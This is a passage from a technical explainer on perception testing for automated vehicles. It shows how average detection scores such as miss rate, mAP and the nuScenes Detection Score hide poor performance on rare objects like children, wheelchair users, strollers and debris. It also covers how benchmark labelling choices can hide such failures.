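# Rare Safety-Critical Objects and Data Slices Hidden by Average Scores

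## Classes, slices and what an average leaves out

Automated vehicles depend on perception software to find the people, vehicles and obstacles around them. Engineers test this software on recorded scenes in which human annotators have marked the objects, and they usually summarize the results as a single average over the whole test set. A system can score well on this average while missing nearly all the wheelchair users or cargo lying in the lane, because a typical test set contains so few of these objects. The problem extends to machine learning in general. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), an early paper on the subject, warned that a model's overall performance can fail to reflect its performance on smaller parts of the data.

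### What an object detector outputs

An object detector takes in an image, or a laser or radar scan, and outputs a set of boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a confidence threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it.

To grade the detector, a tester compares the remaining boxes with the annotators' boxes. A real object with no matching box is a miss, or false negative, and a box with no matching object is a false alarm, or false positive. The tester decides what counts as a match. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) counts two boxes as a match when their centres are within 2 metres of each other. A car detected 2.1 metres from its true position is therefore a miss, although, as the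 paper points out, the vehicle's planning software might handle the error perfectly well.

Three ratios follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.
- The miss rate is the share it fails to report at the threshold in use, so it equals one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of reported boxes that correspond to a real object.

Kaul and colleagues ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and laser data, on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. With a threshold of 0.1, precision was 0.86 for cars and 0.74 for trucks. Recall was 0.60 for cars and 0.43 for trucks, so the detector missed 40% of cars and 57% of trucks.

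Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through, so misses become fewer and false alarms more common. False alarms have costs of their own. With another system on nuScenes, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the vehicle for 19 seconds, and the needless braking it called for added up to a loss of roughly 26 km/h. A miss rate therefore means little unless the threshold and the precision stand next to it. (Average precision, a common score for a single class, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.)

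### Classes, slices and the operational design domain

A slice is a named subset of the test data that shares some property, such as children at night or trucks in heavy rain. A class is a slice defined by the object label. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes slices as semantically coherent, meaning roughly that a person can see what the members have in common. Many slices that matter are not classes. If a dataset labels both people walking and people using wheelchairs as "pedestrian", wheelchair users are a slice within that class, and a table of results by class does not show their results separately.

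Prevalence, the share of all cases that belong to a slice, depends on where and when the vehicle drives. Engineers design a driving system for a set of conditions called its operational design domain (ODD), which can restrict both. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and lists weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features among the possible restrictions. The ODD also limits what a developer has to prove. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A system restricted to motorways will meet many lorries but very few wheelchair users. A test set recorded in city centres has a different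 mix, so prevalence in the data can differ considerably from prevalence in the ODD.

A slice's precision depends on how common the slice is, but its recall does not, provided the cases within it stay similar. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of a classifier that finds 68% of positive cases and correctly rejects 96% of negative ones. Given 100 cases of each kind, it raises 68 correct alarms and 4 false ones, for a precision of 94.4%. With the same 100 positives but 1,900 negatives, the same classifier at the same threshold raises 76 false alarms, and precision drops to 47.2%. Poor precision on a rare object may therefore reflect its rarity more than any weakness in recognising it.

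### The overall miss rate as a weighted sum

Suppose that every object in a test set belongs to exactly one slice. Write pₛ for the prevalence of slice s and mₛ for its miss rate. If the set holds N objects, slice s contributes N × pₛ × mₛ misses. Adding these up and dividing by N gives the overall miss rate M:

M = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₖmₖ

Slices can overlap, so a child at night would count once under "children" and again under "night". Cutting the data into pieces that do not overlap avoids this. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does so in a template for arguing that a perception component is safe enough. It uses the same identity, known as the law of total probability, to combine error rates under different conditions of weather, lighting and object appearance. An extra slice holds everything that meets none of the named conditions, so that the prevalences add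 up to one. The paper suggests taking the prevalences from outside sources, such as weather bureaus for rainfall and sales statistics for vehicle colours and shapes.

A rare slice has little effect on an average score. In a hypothetical test set of 100,000 objects, 100 are wheelchair users, a prevalence of 0.1%. Three detectors are evaluated on it.

| Detector | Misses among 99,900 other objects | Misses among 100 wheelchair users | Overall miss rate |
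|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,995 | 0 | 4.995% |
| B | 4,995 | 100 | 5.095% |
| C | 4,795 | 100 | 4.895% |

Detector A finds every wheelchair user and detector B finds none, yet their overall miss rates differ by only 0.1 percentage point. Detector C also misses every wheelchair user, but it does slightly better on everything else, so its overall miss rate is lower than A's. A team that picked its next release by overall miss rate would choose C.

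The identity also limits what we can infer from a low overall miss rate. A slice that fails completely adds its full prevalence to M, so an overall miss rate of 5% rules out complete failure only in slices that make up more than 5% of the objects. Any rarer slice could have a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 100%. Lowering M to 1% would also rule out complete failure in slices between 1% and 5%, but it still wouldn't constrain the miss rate for wheelchair users, who make up 0.1% of the objects.

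M is a micro-average, which gives every object equal weight. A common response to rare classes is to use a macro-average instead, the plain mean of the per-class scores, which gives every class equal weight. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) interprets macro-averaged recall as an estimate of the chance that the classifier is right about an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. If wheelchair users were one of ten classes, their weight would rise from 0.1% to 10%, and complete failure on them would lower the macro-average by up to 10 points.

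Macro-averaging is a real improvement, but the result is still an average. Nine classes at 95% recall and one at zero give a macro recall of 85.5%, and so do ten classes at 85.5% each. Distinguishing the two detectors requires the recall of each class, or the worst one reported beside the mean. In a worked example by Baygin and colleagues, one class has a recall of 50%, while the micro-average is 80% and the macro-average 74.4%. The macro-average is lower, but a reader could not identify the failing class from it. Macro-averaging over classes also does little to reveal poor performance on a slice within a class. Wheelchair users labelled as pedestrians, for example, still account for only a small share of the pedestrian score.

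### Frequency and harm

Prevalence, or how often something occurs in the data, is a poor guide to how much a failure matters. Safety engineers use severity for that. FAME's *Severity* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, follows the standard ISO 26262 and defines severity as an estimate of the extent of harm to people in a potentially hazardous event. The standard has four severity classes, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal events.

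A simple formula keeps the quantities separate:

expected harm from a slice = exposure × miss rate × severity

Exposure is the number of times the vehicle meets members of the slice in a given period, and severity is the expected harm from a miss that nothing later corrects. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 objects in the example are parked cars, detector B misses 5% of them, and each miss causes one unit of harm. The parked cars then account for 3,000 units. If each missed wheelchair user causes 100 units, the 100 misses in that slice account for 10,000. That is more than three times the harm from parked cars, the largest group in the data, even though the wheelchair slice moved the overall miss rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

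The formula is best treated as an aid to thinking. Its harm units are invented, and in practice somebody has to choose them. ISO 26262 does not use this multiplication. As O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications* explains, the standard treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but engineers estimate the two separately. They then combine them with controllability, roughly how well the people involved could still avert the harm, to get a safety level that determines which requirements apply.

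Severity also varies within a slice. Kaul and colleagues compare missing a parked car 50 metres away in an adjacent lane with missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Both misses lower recall by the same amount. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception, describes a scene in which a vehicle has a collision at an intersection because its detector misses one car crossing from the left. Over 28 frames the safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector handles the rest of the scene well. The scene shows that a detector can keep a fairly high F1 score while missing the object that matters most for safety. However, it was hand-picked, and the same paper reports that performance and safety correlate strongly in most scenarios.

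### From a miss to a crash

A missed object leads to a collision only if several other things also go wrong. Salay and colleagues split the probability of a crash into three factors: how often a dangerous driving scenario arises, how often the harmful pattern of perception errors occurs within it, and how often a crash then follows. A cautious analyst can set the last factor to one, though other sensors, later frames and the vehicle's planning software may keep it lower.

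Automated vehicles seldom rely on one sensor, so other sensors can help when one fails. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that with two independent sensing subsystems, a sensing failure would require both to fail at exactly the same time. This holds only if the failures are independent and the vehicle acts on the right sensor's output. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes how the second condition can fail when the radar detects an obstacle, the camera-based detector misses it, and the system relies on the camera and discards the radar detection as false.

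Later frames help because a camera records many images a second, and tracking software keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. In an example with a stopped car, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use a tracker that drops an object only after nine consecutive missed detections. Five further misses then lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of frames, and frames were independent, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But frames are often not independent. Salay and colleagues contrast errors due to rain, which they treat as independent from one frame to the next, with errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which persist for as long as that car is in view. A detector that misses a rare object, such as an overturned trailer, because it has never learned what one looks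 like will probably miss it in the next frame too.

Planning and luck account for much of the remainder. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) note in *MTBF Model for AVs* that failing to detect the vehicle in front may have no consequences if that vehicle is pulling away. They estimate the collision rate by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. This treats the error and the situation as independent, which seems doubtful for some of the slices of most interest. Fallen cargo, for example, looks unusual, and because it is stationary, the vehicle is always approaching it.

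To estimate how many misses are harmless, Kaul and colleagues tracked each missed object on nuScenes over time and calculated the hardest braking it would have required. Depending on the detector and the class, 70% to 84% of these objects would have required less than 2 m/s², which they rate as safe. The remaining share probably overstates the danger, since roughly 90% of the missed cars they rated critical were off the vehicle's path. They calculated these figures from recordings, with no planner reacting to the errors. A closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated vehicle does react, gives a more direct check. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses one to compare its own safety metric with collision rates.

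The 70% to 84% also covers only cars and trucks. The braking calculation uses distance, speed and acceleration but not the kind of object, so a child and a van in the same position and motion would get the same score.

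## Reading a headline detection score

Published results for object detectors usually lead with mean average precision (mAP) rather than a miss rate. mAP combines every class and every confidence threshold into one number between 0 and 100. That makes detectors easy to compare, but anyone who wants to know how well a detector handles children or strollers has to break mAP down, starting with the score for a single class.

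### Average precision for one class

Suppose a test set contains four strollers, and a detector outputs six boxes labelled "stroller". To compute average precision (AP), the tester sorts the boxes by confidence and works down the list. A box is correct if it matches a stroller that no earlier box has matched. After each box, the tester recalculates precision and recall for the list so far.

| Rank | Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
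|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | No | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.60 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.50 | No | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.30 | Yes | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | 0.10 | No | 50% | 75% |

Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and AP is the area under it. In the simplest version, each stroller the detector finds adds a strip one quarter wide and as tall as the precision at that point. The detector never finds the fourth stroller, which therefore adds nothing:

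AP = ¼ × (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0) = 0.57

Papers usually write this as 57. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve and in what they count as a match. *nuScenes*, the paper by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues that introduced the dataset, matches boxes by the distance between their centres. The usual alternative is to measure how much the boxes overlap, but a small position error can leave a pedestrian's box with no overlap. The paper computes AP four times, accepting matches within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results.

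They also discard the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because scores there are noisy. If no point on the curve reaches 10% on both, the class scores zero. A detector that finds 8% of the strollers therefore gets the same AP as one that finds none.

### From AP to mAP and the nuScenes Detection Score

The mAP is the plain mean of AP over the classes a benchmark counts. For nuScenes, with a set of classes C and a set of matching distances D:

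mAP = (1 / (|C| × |D|)) × Σ AP(c, d), summed over every class c and distance d

The nuScenes mAP is a macro-average, so each of the ten official classes counts for a tenth, however rare it is. Cars make up 31% of the training annotations and construction vehicles 0.7%. *MambaFusion* (2026), which presents a multi-sensor detector, reports an AP of 90.1 for cars and 32.8 for construction vehicles.

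nuScenes scores detections of vehicles only up to 50 metres away, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40 metres, and traffic cones and barriers up to 30 metres (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026). Missing every pedestrian at 45 metres therefore does not lower a detector's score.

The main nuScenes ranking uses a broader measure, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Half of it comes from mAP and half from five error terms:

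NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, mTP))]

Here mAP runs from 0 to 1, and mTP stands for each of the five errors in turn, averaged over classes. The five errors are in position (metres), size, orientation (radians), velocity (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. The formula caps each error at 1.

TP stands for "true positive", because the errors are computed only from boxes that match a real object within 2 metres. A missed object has no box, so it has no position or velocity error and doesn't count in this half of the score. The exception is a class whose recall never reaches 10%, for which all five errors are set to 1. A detector that finds only the nearest 15% of strollers but places them precisely can still do very well on the error terms for strollers.

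Caesar and colleagues tested PointPillars, which uses a laser scanner (lidar), and MonoDIS, which uses cameras. Their mAP was almost the same, at 30.5 and 30.4, but their NDS values were 45.3 and 38.4. PointPillars had the higher NDS mainly because its average position error was 0.52 metres against 0.74 for MonoDIS, and its velocity error was 0.32 metres per second against 1.55. A team choosing by NDS would have picked PointPillars, even though its AP for bicycles was only 1.1, compared with 24.5 for MonoDIS.

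The error terms do measure something useful for driving. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which NDS correlated better than mAP with how well the vehicle's planning software performed. But a reader concerned about misses should look at the AP half of NDS separately.

### How other benchmarks weight rare classes

COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, gives equal weight to each of its 80 classes. It reports AP separately for small, medium and large objects, but not for rare classes. LVIS, which has about 1,200 classes, reports AP overall and separately for rare classes (those in 1 to 10 training images), common classes (11 to 100) and frequent classes (more than 100). Readers can therefore see a collapse on rare classes, although each group score is still an average over hundreds of classes.

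Waymo Open, a large driving dataset, scores vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a detector's performance on strollers or debris doesn't directly affect its score. *STELLAR* (2026), a paper on scaling up 3D perception models, needed an internal dataset to test harder classes such as strollers, animals and traffic cones. Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, has 26 classes and covers unusual objects much better. But each class is only 1/26 of the mean, so failing completely on one lowers a detector's mAP by only about 3.8 points.

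| Benchmark | Classes scored | Weight of one class in mAP | Separate score for rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 80 | 1.25% | No |
| LVIS | About 1,200 | About 0.08% | Yes |
| Waymo Open | 3 | 33%, with rare classes left out | No |
| nuScenes | 10 | 10% | No |
| Argoverse 2 | 26 | 3.8% | No |

### What happens when rare classes count

Researchers call a dataset long-tailed when a few classes are very common and many are rare. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) retrained existing detectors on the rare nuScenes classes as well as the common ones. At first the AP was 0.1 for both children and strollers. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* and have since added detectors from 2026.

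Their protocol uses 18 nuScenes classes instead of the official ten. They retrain each detector on all 18, so a low score can't be put down to the detector never having seen the class, and test it on the official validation set. They then report mAP for three groups, according to the number of labelled instances:

- five common classes with more than 50,000 instances each (cars, adults, trucks, barriers and traffic cones)
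- seven medium classes with 5,000 to 50,000, including bicycles, buses and construction workers
- six rare classes with fewer than 5,000 (children, strollers, police officers, emergency vehicles, debris and personal mobility devices such as scooters)

The comparison includes the detector from *FOMO-3D* (2026), which uses large pretrained image models to recognise rare objects, and the study's own method, multi-modal late fusion (MMLF). These are the main results:

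| Detector | Sensors | All 18 | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseBEV | Camera | 29.7 | 54.9 | 33.1 | 4.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| FSHNet | Lidar | 41.6 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 3.3 |
| BEVFusion-L | Lidar | 42.5 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 10.6 |
| CMT | Both | 44.4 | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| CLOCS (with Co-DINO) | Both | 45.2 | 73.3 | 50.9 | 15.1 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 45.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 12.8 |
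| CCF | Both | 47.1 | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D | Both | 54.6 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| MMLF (with Co-DINO) | Both | 57.0 | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

CCF, published in 2026, scores 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Its overall mAP is the mean of the group scores, weighted by the number of classes in each:

(5 × 79.8 + 7 × 56.2 + 6 × 9.2) / 18 = 47.1

The six rare classes are a third of the list but contribute only 3.1 of CCF's 47.1 mAP points. If CCF scored zero on all six, its mAP would still be 44.0, close to CMT's.

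The overall ranking can also point the wrong way. CCF beats BEVFusion by 1.6 points overall but trails it by 3.6 on rare classes. Among the lidar detectors, FSHNet leads BEVFusion-L by 6.7 points on common classes and trails by 7.3 on rare ones. Their overall scores are within a point of each other, so the headline conceals two very different detectors. (BEVFusion-L's group scores average to 42.3, slightly below the published 42.5, but this doesn't change the order.)

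The official ten-class benchmark makes the gap still harder to see. Ma and colleagues report mAPs of 68.1 for FSHNet, 70.3 for CMT and 73.1 for MMLF on that benchmark, a range of five points. The same detectors score 3.3, 4.8 and 29.2 on the six rare classes.

MMLF does better because it uses each sensor for its strengths. Lidar measures position accurately, but a small object returns so few laser points that even people struggle to pick out a stroller. Cameras are better at telling objects apart. The method runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately, projects the lidar boxes onto the image and pairs those that overlap. When the labels disagree, it keeps the lidar position and the camera label. It lowers the confidence of lidar boxes with no camera partner and discards camera boxes with no lidar partner. Adding this pairing to a version of CenterPoint raised the score on rare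 classes from 4.3 to 16.9. Extra training images for the camera detector raised it to 23.5, and better ways of combining the confidence scores raised it to 29.2. Common classes gained only 3.6 points over the same steps.

The 29.2 is itself an average. The AP is 45.4 for strollers, 32.1 for children, 16.1 for police officers and 11.4 for debris. AP also varies with distance within each class. For children, it is 37.0 at less than 30 metres and 1.5 beyond that. For personal mobility devices, it falls from 48.9 to zero.

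The rare classes score higher on Argoverse 2 than on nuScenes, with 30.2 for CenterPoint, 37.6 for CCF and 45.3 for MMLF. The ratio between the most and least common class is larger in Argoverse 2 (2,500 against 1,670), but Ma and colleagues suggest that each rare class has more examples. If so, the number of training examples matters more than how rare the class is relative to cars.

Earlier evidence from Europe shows a similar gap. Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023), in *Zenseact Open Dataset*, trained CenterPoint on recordings from 14 countries and found an AP below 10 for nearly half the classes they analysed. Distance explains part of this result, because they scored objects out to 250 metres and mAP fell from 33 within 50 metres to 1 beyond 150. In a separate test on traffic signs, they avoided the distance problem by using a classifier. Its accuracy was 93.4% on the ten most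 common signs and 65.4% on the ten least common, even after they excluded signs with fewer than ten validation examples.

### Partial credit for the wrong label

A vehicle that mistakes a child for an adult still knows that a person is there. Ordinary AP treats the mistake as a missed child and a false adult. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a hierarchical AP, based on the nuScenes family tree of classes, in which children, adults and police officers are siblings under "pedestrian". To score children, the tester takes every box labelled "child" and applies one of three rules:

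- **Level 0:** a box on a child is correct, and any other box is a false alarm. This is ordinary AP.
- **Level 1:** a box on a sibling, such as an adult, counts neither for nor against the detector.
- **Level 2:** a box on any other labelled object is ignored in the same way, so only boxes that match no object are false alarms.

With MMLF, the score for children rises from 32.1 at level 0 to 44.7 at level 1, but only to 44.9 at level 2. The score for construction workers rises from 63.9 to 73.5 to 76.5 over the same levels. Most of the confusion is therefore between classes in the same family. The study finds that detectors tend to mistake a rare class for the most common one in its family, which is adults for pedestrians and cars for vehicles.

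However, the rules as defined only stop an adult labelled "child" from lowering the score for children. A child labelled "adult" still counts as a missed child because no "child" box matches it. This is probably why CenterPoint's score for children stays at 0.1 on all three levels. Hierarchical AP is useful for diagnosing false alarms, but it can't establish whether the child was detected at all.

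To find that out, a tester would calculate the share of real children matched by a box of any class. The study reports a similar measure, an average recall of 95.5% for CenterPoint, but it covers all pedestrians, most of whom are adults. Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced MMLF's camera detector with the human annotators' boxes and labels. The rare-class score rose from 29.2 to 73.6, even though every 3D box still came from the lidar detector. So for many rare objects, the lidar detector produces a box, but the system fails to recognize the object.

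How much a wrong label matters depends on the object. *FOMO-3D* shows a scene in which a lidar detector labels an emergency vehicle as a car. The camera model gets it right, but the combined system loses the correct label. A planner would still avoid hitting the vehicle, though it might not give way to it.

### AP and the miss rate in use

AP uses confidence values only to rank the boxes. Suppose a second detector outputs the same six stroller boxes as in the worked example, each with half the confidence. The order is unchanged, so its AP is also 57. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the original detector reports four boxes and finds two of the four strollers, for a miss rate of 50%. The second detector's highest confidence is 0.45, so it reports no boxes and misses all four strollers.

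AP alone doesn't determine a detector's miss rate, and this problem is likely to be worse for rare classes. Ma and colleagues observe that detectors give rare classes lower confidence on average than common ones. A single confidence threshold for all classes will therefore tend to discard a larger share of stroller boxes than car boxes.

AP can even rise while recall falls. Adding the camera detector to CenterPoint raised mAP from 40.4 to 57.0, but average recall fell slightly, from 96.2% to 95.9% for objects that were at least 80% visible and from 84.1% to 83.2% for those less than 40% visible. The gain in mAP came from fewer false alarms and better labels. With fewer false alarms, engineers could lower the detection threshold to reduce misses. Readers can tell whether they have done so only from the miss rate at the threshold they choose.

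### AP with only a few objects

When a class has few objects, a single box can change its AP considerably. In a hypothetical test set with 20 strollers, a detector that finds ten and raises no false alarms has an AP of 50 by the simple formula above. If it also raises one false alarm, with higher confidence than any of the correct boxes, precision becomes 1/2 at the first stroller, 2/3 at the second and 10/11 at the tenth, and the AP drops to 40. If the test set had 2,000 strollers and the detector found 1,000, the same false alarm would lower the AP only from 50 to 49.7.

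The number of independent examples may also be smaller than the number of labelled instances. nuScenes scenes last 20 seconds and are labelled twice a second, so one stroller that stays in view throughout can supply 40 instances.

Ma and colleagues report that the score varies by less than 1% between training runs. That figure covers variation from retraining the detector, but not from which strollers were included in the validation set. A difference of a few points on a rare class is therefore hard to interpret without a confidence interval.

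### What mAP is good for

The main argument for mAP is that a single score over all classes makes selective reporting harder. KITTI, an influential driving dataset from 2012, ranked methods separately for each class and difficulty level and had no overall score. Fong and colleagues, who include some of the creators of nuScenes, recall that most papers at the time compared methods only on cars at medium difficulty. Researchers could pick whichever ranking favoured their method, and rare classes got little attention.

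Because mAP covers all thresholds, it also lets researchers compare detectors before anyone has decided how to trade misses against false alarms. It is fairly repeatable, too. Across published detectors, Fong and colleagues found a 99.7% correlation between results on the nuScenes validation and test sets, compared with 89.8% for Waymo Open and 82.4% for KITTI. The nuScenes correlation is high partly because both sets come from the same districts of Boston and Singapore, so it is weaker evidence of how detectors would rank in another city.

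These are good reasons to use mAP for choosing which detectors to develop further. For a safety assessment, the AP of each class is a better starting point, and it needs no extra calculation because it is already computed to get mAP. nuScenes has breakdowns by class and distance, but the default leaderboard view omits them to keep the page simple.

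## Checking which categories the labels merge or drop

A table of AP by class covers only the classes that the benchmark's designers chose to score. Before relying on one, a tester should compare it with the list of labels the annotators used and with the objects the vehicle will meet in its ODD. A category can go missing in three ways:

- Annotators labelled it separately, but the designers merged it with another category before scoring.
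- Annotators labelled it, but the benchmark does not score it.
- Annotators never labelled it, because they gave the objects a broader label or no box at all.

In the first two cases, the tester can recover the category from the annotation files, but in the third, someone has to relabel the recordings.

### From 23 nuScenes classes to ten

The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes. Caesar and colleagues merged similar ones and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. The table shows the classes merged into "pedestrian" and the nine that the benchmark does not score. The counts come from the data card *NuScenes Dataset*.

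| Annotators' label | Boxes | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | Pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | Pedestrian |
| Pushable or pullable object | 24,605 | Not scored |
| Debris | 3,016 | Not scored |
| Bicycle rack | 2,713 | Not scored |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Not scored |
| Animal | 787 | Not scored |
| Police car | 638 | Not scored |
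| Wheelchair | 503 | Not scored |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | Not scored |
| Ambulance | 49 | Not scored |

Children account for 2,066 of the 220,194 pedestrian boxes, or about 0.9%. Suppose a detector finds half of the children and 95% of everyone else. Its recall for the merged class is:

0.0094 × 0.50 + 0.9906 × 0.95 = 0.946

The pedestrian score would be 0.950 if the detector found children as reliably as everyone else, and 0.941 if it missed every child. The scores are too close to tell the three detectors apart.

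The 10,000 rule does not fully explain which classes are scored. Pushable and pullable objects, such as shopping carts, have twice as many boxes as bicycles, yet only bicycles are a scored class. Construction workers fall below the limit but are still scored because the designers merged them with other pedestrians, which they could also have done with wheelchair users.

Leaving out a class can penalise a detector for finding objects in that class. Suppose a detector reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. If the scoring software has deleted the wheelchair user's box, the detection matches no labelled object and counts as a false alarm. A developer could then improve the pedestrian score by suppressing detections of wheelchair users. It is safer for the software to keep the box and leave any detection that matches it out of the score, so a tester should check whether the software keeps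 or deletes these boxes.

The 18-class protocol in the previous section brought back children, strollers and debris but has no wheelchair class, so its results provide no separate evidence about wheelchair users.

Written summaries of a dataset can be wrong about which categories are labelled and how many objects each contains. The nuScenes data card's section on human attributes describes age as not annotated and wheelchair users as not explicitly categorised, although the card's own table counts both children and wheelchairs. Scale AI's *nuScenes by Motional*, a page by the company that labelled the data, lists 208,240 traffic cones, but that is the number of adults, and the data card lists 97,959 cones. It is better to count the labels in the annotation files.

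### How other datasets label the same objects

KITTI has labels for pedestrians, seated people, cyclists, cars, vans, trucks and trams (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023, *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*). Its benchmark scores only three classes. Waymo Open has labels for signs but leaves them out of its ranking, according to the benchmark's rules (Waymo, *3D Detection*).

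Argoverse 2 has much finer labels. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, complain that earlier datasets did not let researchers evaluate the detection of strollers and wheelchairs. They labelled 30 categories and score the 26 with at least 6,000 boxes. This limit is much more lenient than the 10,000 boxes nuScenes requires, because Argoverse 2 has labels ten times a second and nuScenes only twice. A single object would reach the limit after ten minutes in view in Argoverse 2, and after 83 minutes in nuScenes.

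*TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent dataset of mainly highway driving recorded from a heavy truck, goes back to broad classes. It groups its detailed labels into nine scored categories. "Person" includes animals and people directing traffic, "two-wheel" includes wheelchairs as well as bicycles and motorcycles, and "vehicle" includes school buses.

| Dataset | Scored classes | Children | Wheelchairs | Emergency vehicles | School buses |
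|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3 | No separate label | No separate label | No separate label | No separate label |
| Waymo Open | 3 | No separate label | No separate label | No separate label | No separate label |
| nuScenes | 10 | Merged | Labelled, not scored | Labelled, not scored | No separate label |
| Argoverse 2 | 26 | No separate label | Scored | No separate label | Scored |
| TruckDrive | 9 | No separate label | Merged | Scored | Merged |

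None of the five reports a separate score for children, and only nuScenes has labels that would let a tester calculate one. A dataset with more classes may also still lack the ones a tester needs. Argoverse 2 has separate classes for dogs and message-board trailers, but its annotators labeled ambulances as "truck" and fire trucks as "large vehicle".

### What the annotators were told

A class name can be misleading without its definition. In Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*, the "wheelchair" class covers the chair itself, along with low-speed seated scooters. A separate "wheeled rider" class covers people carried by a wheeled device. The definitions leave it unclear whether that class includes a person in a wheelchair, so a tester would need to check some examples before taking a good wheelchair score as evidence that the detector finds the occupant.

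*Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot. It also has a class for portable personal mobility vehicles, such as electric scooters, hoverboards and segways. Neither definition clearly fits a wheelchair user, so two annotators might choose different classes. General labelling instructions from Scale AI include a "pedestrian with object" category that covers someone carrying a baby or pushing a stroller, but also someone on a skateboard.

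Age is difficult to label even with clear instructions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues added labels for age and means of transport to about 90,000 people in six driving datasets. Annotators were to choose "kid" only for someone who was clearly a child, up to about 12 years old, and "unknown" when in doubt. Children made up between 0.3% and 2.7% of the people in each dataset, and wheelchair users between 0 and 0.09%. In nuImages, a companion to nuScenes, annotators labeled 0.95% of people as children and 2.72% as of unknown age.

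Five annotators labelled the same 5,400 people so that the researchers could measure agreement. On age, the agreement was 94.7%, which sounds excellent. But nearly everyone in the sample is an adult, so annotators who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 90.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for this, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

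(0.947 − 0.909) / (1 − 0.909) = 0.42

Kappa was 0.84 for means of transport. Most of the disagreement on age involved the label "unknown". Even without those cases, annotators disagreed about whether 50 people were adults or children. At a prevalence of about 1%, a sample of this size would contain only about 50 to 60 children.

### How label errors affect a rare class

A small error rate in a common class can swamp a rare one. Imagine a test set of 208,000 adults and 2,000 children in which annotators mistakenly mark 0.5% of the adults as children. That adds 1,040 adults to the child slice, so about a third of it is now adults. If the detector finds 50% of the real children and 95% of adults, the measured recall for "children" is:

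(2,000 × 0.50 + 1,040 × 0.95) / 3,040 = 0.65

The opposite error, labelling children as adults, barely changes the adult result but can also make the result for children look better than it should. If annotators label only the obvious children as children, the slice will contain mostly children who are close and clearly visible, and they are probably easier for the detector too.

Missing boxes are harder to find because there is no box to inspect. Fong and colleagues describe how the nuScenes team checked the position, size and class of each tracked object, then rendered videos of every scene and found several objects without boxes. An object that both the annotators and the detector overlook does not count as a miss. This could easily happen with dark debris on a dark road.

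A reviewer can check every box of a rare class by hand. The 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes would take perhaps a day. Finding wheelchair users among the 208,240 adult boxes would take much longer, though the reviewer could start with a sample.

### Size limits and ignore rules

Benchmarks also exclude individual objects from classes they do score. Some of these exclusions are hard to avoid, since a person three pixels tall is too small to label. But exclusions tend to remove the most difficult cases, and they can affect some groups more than others.

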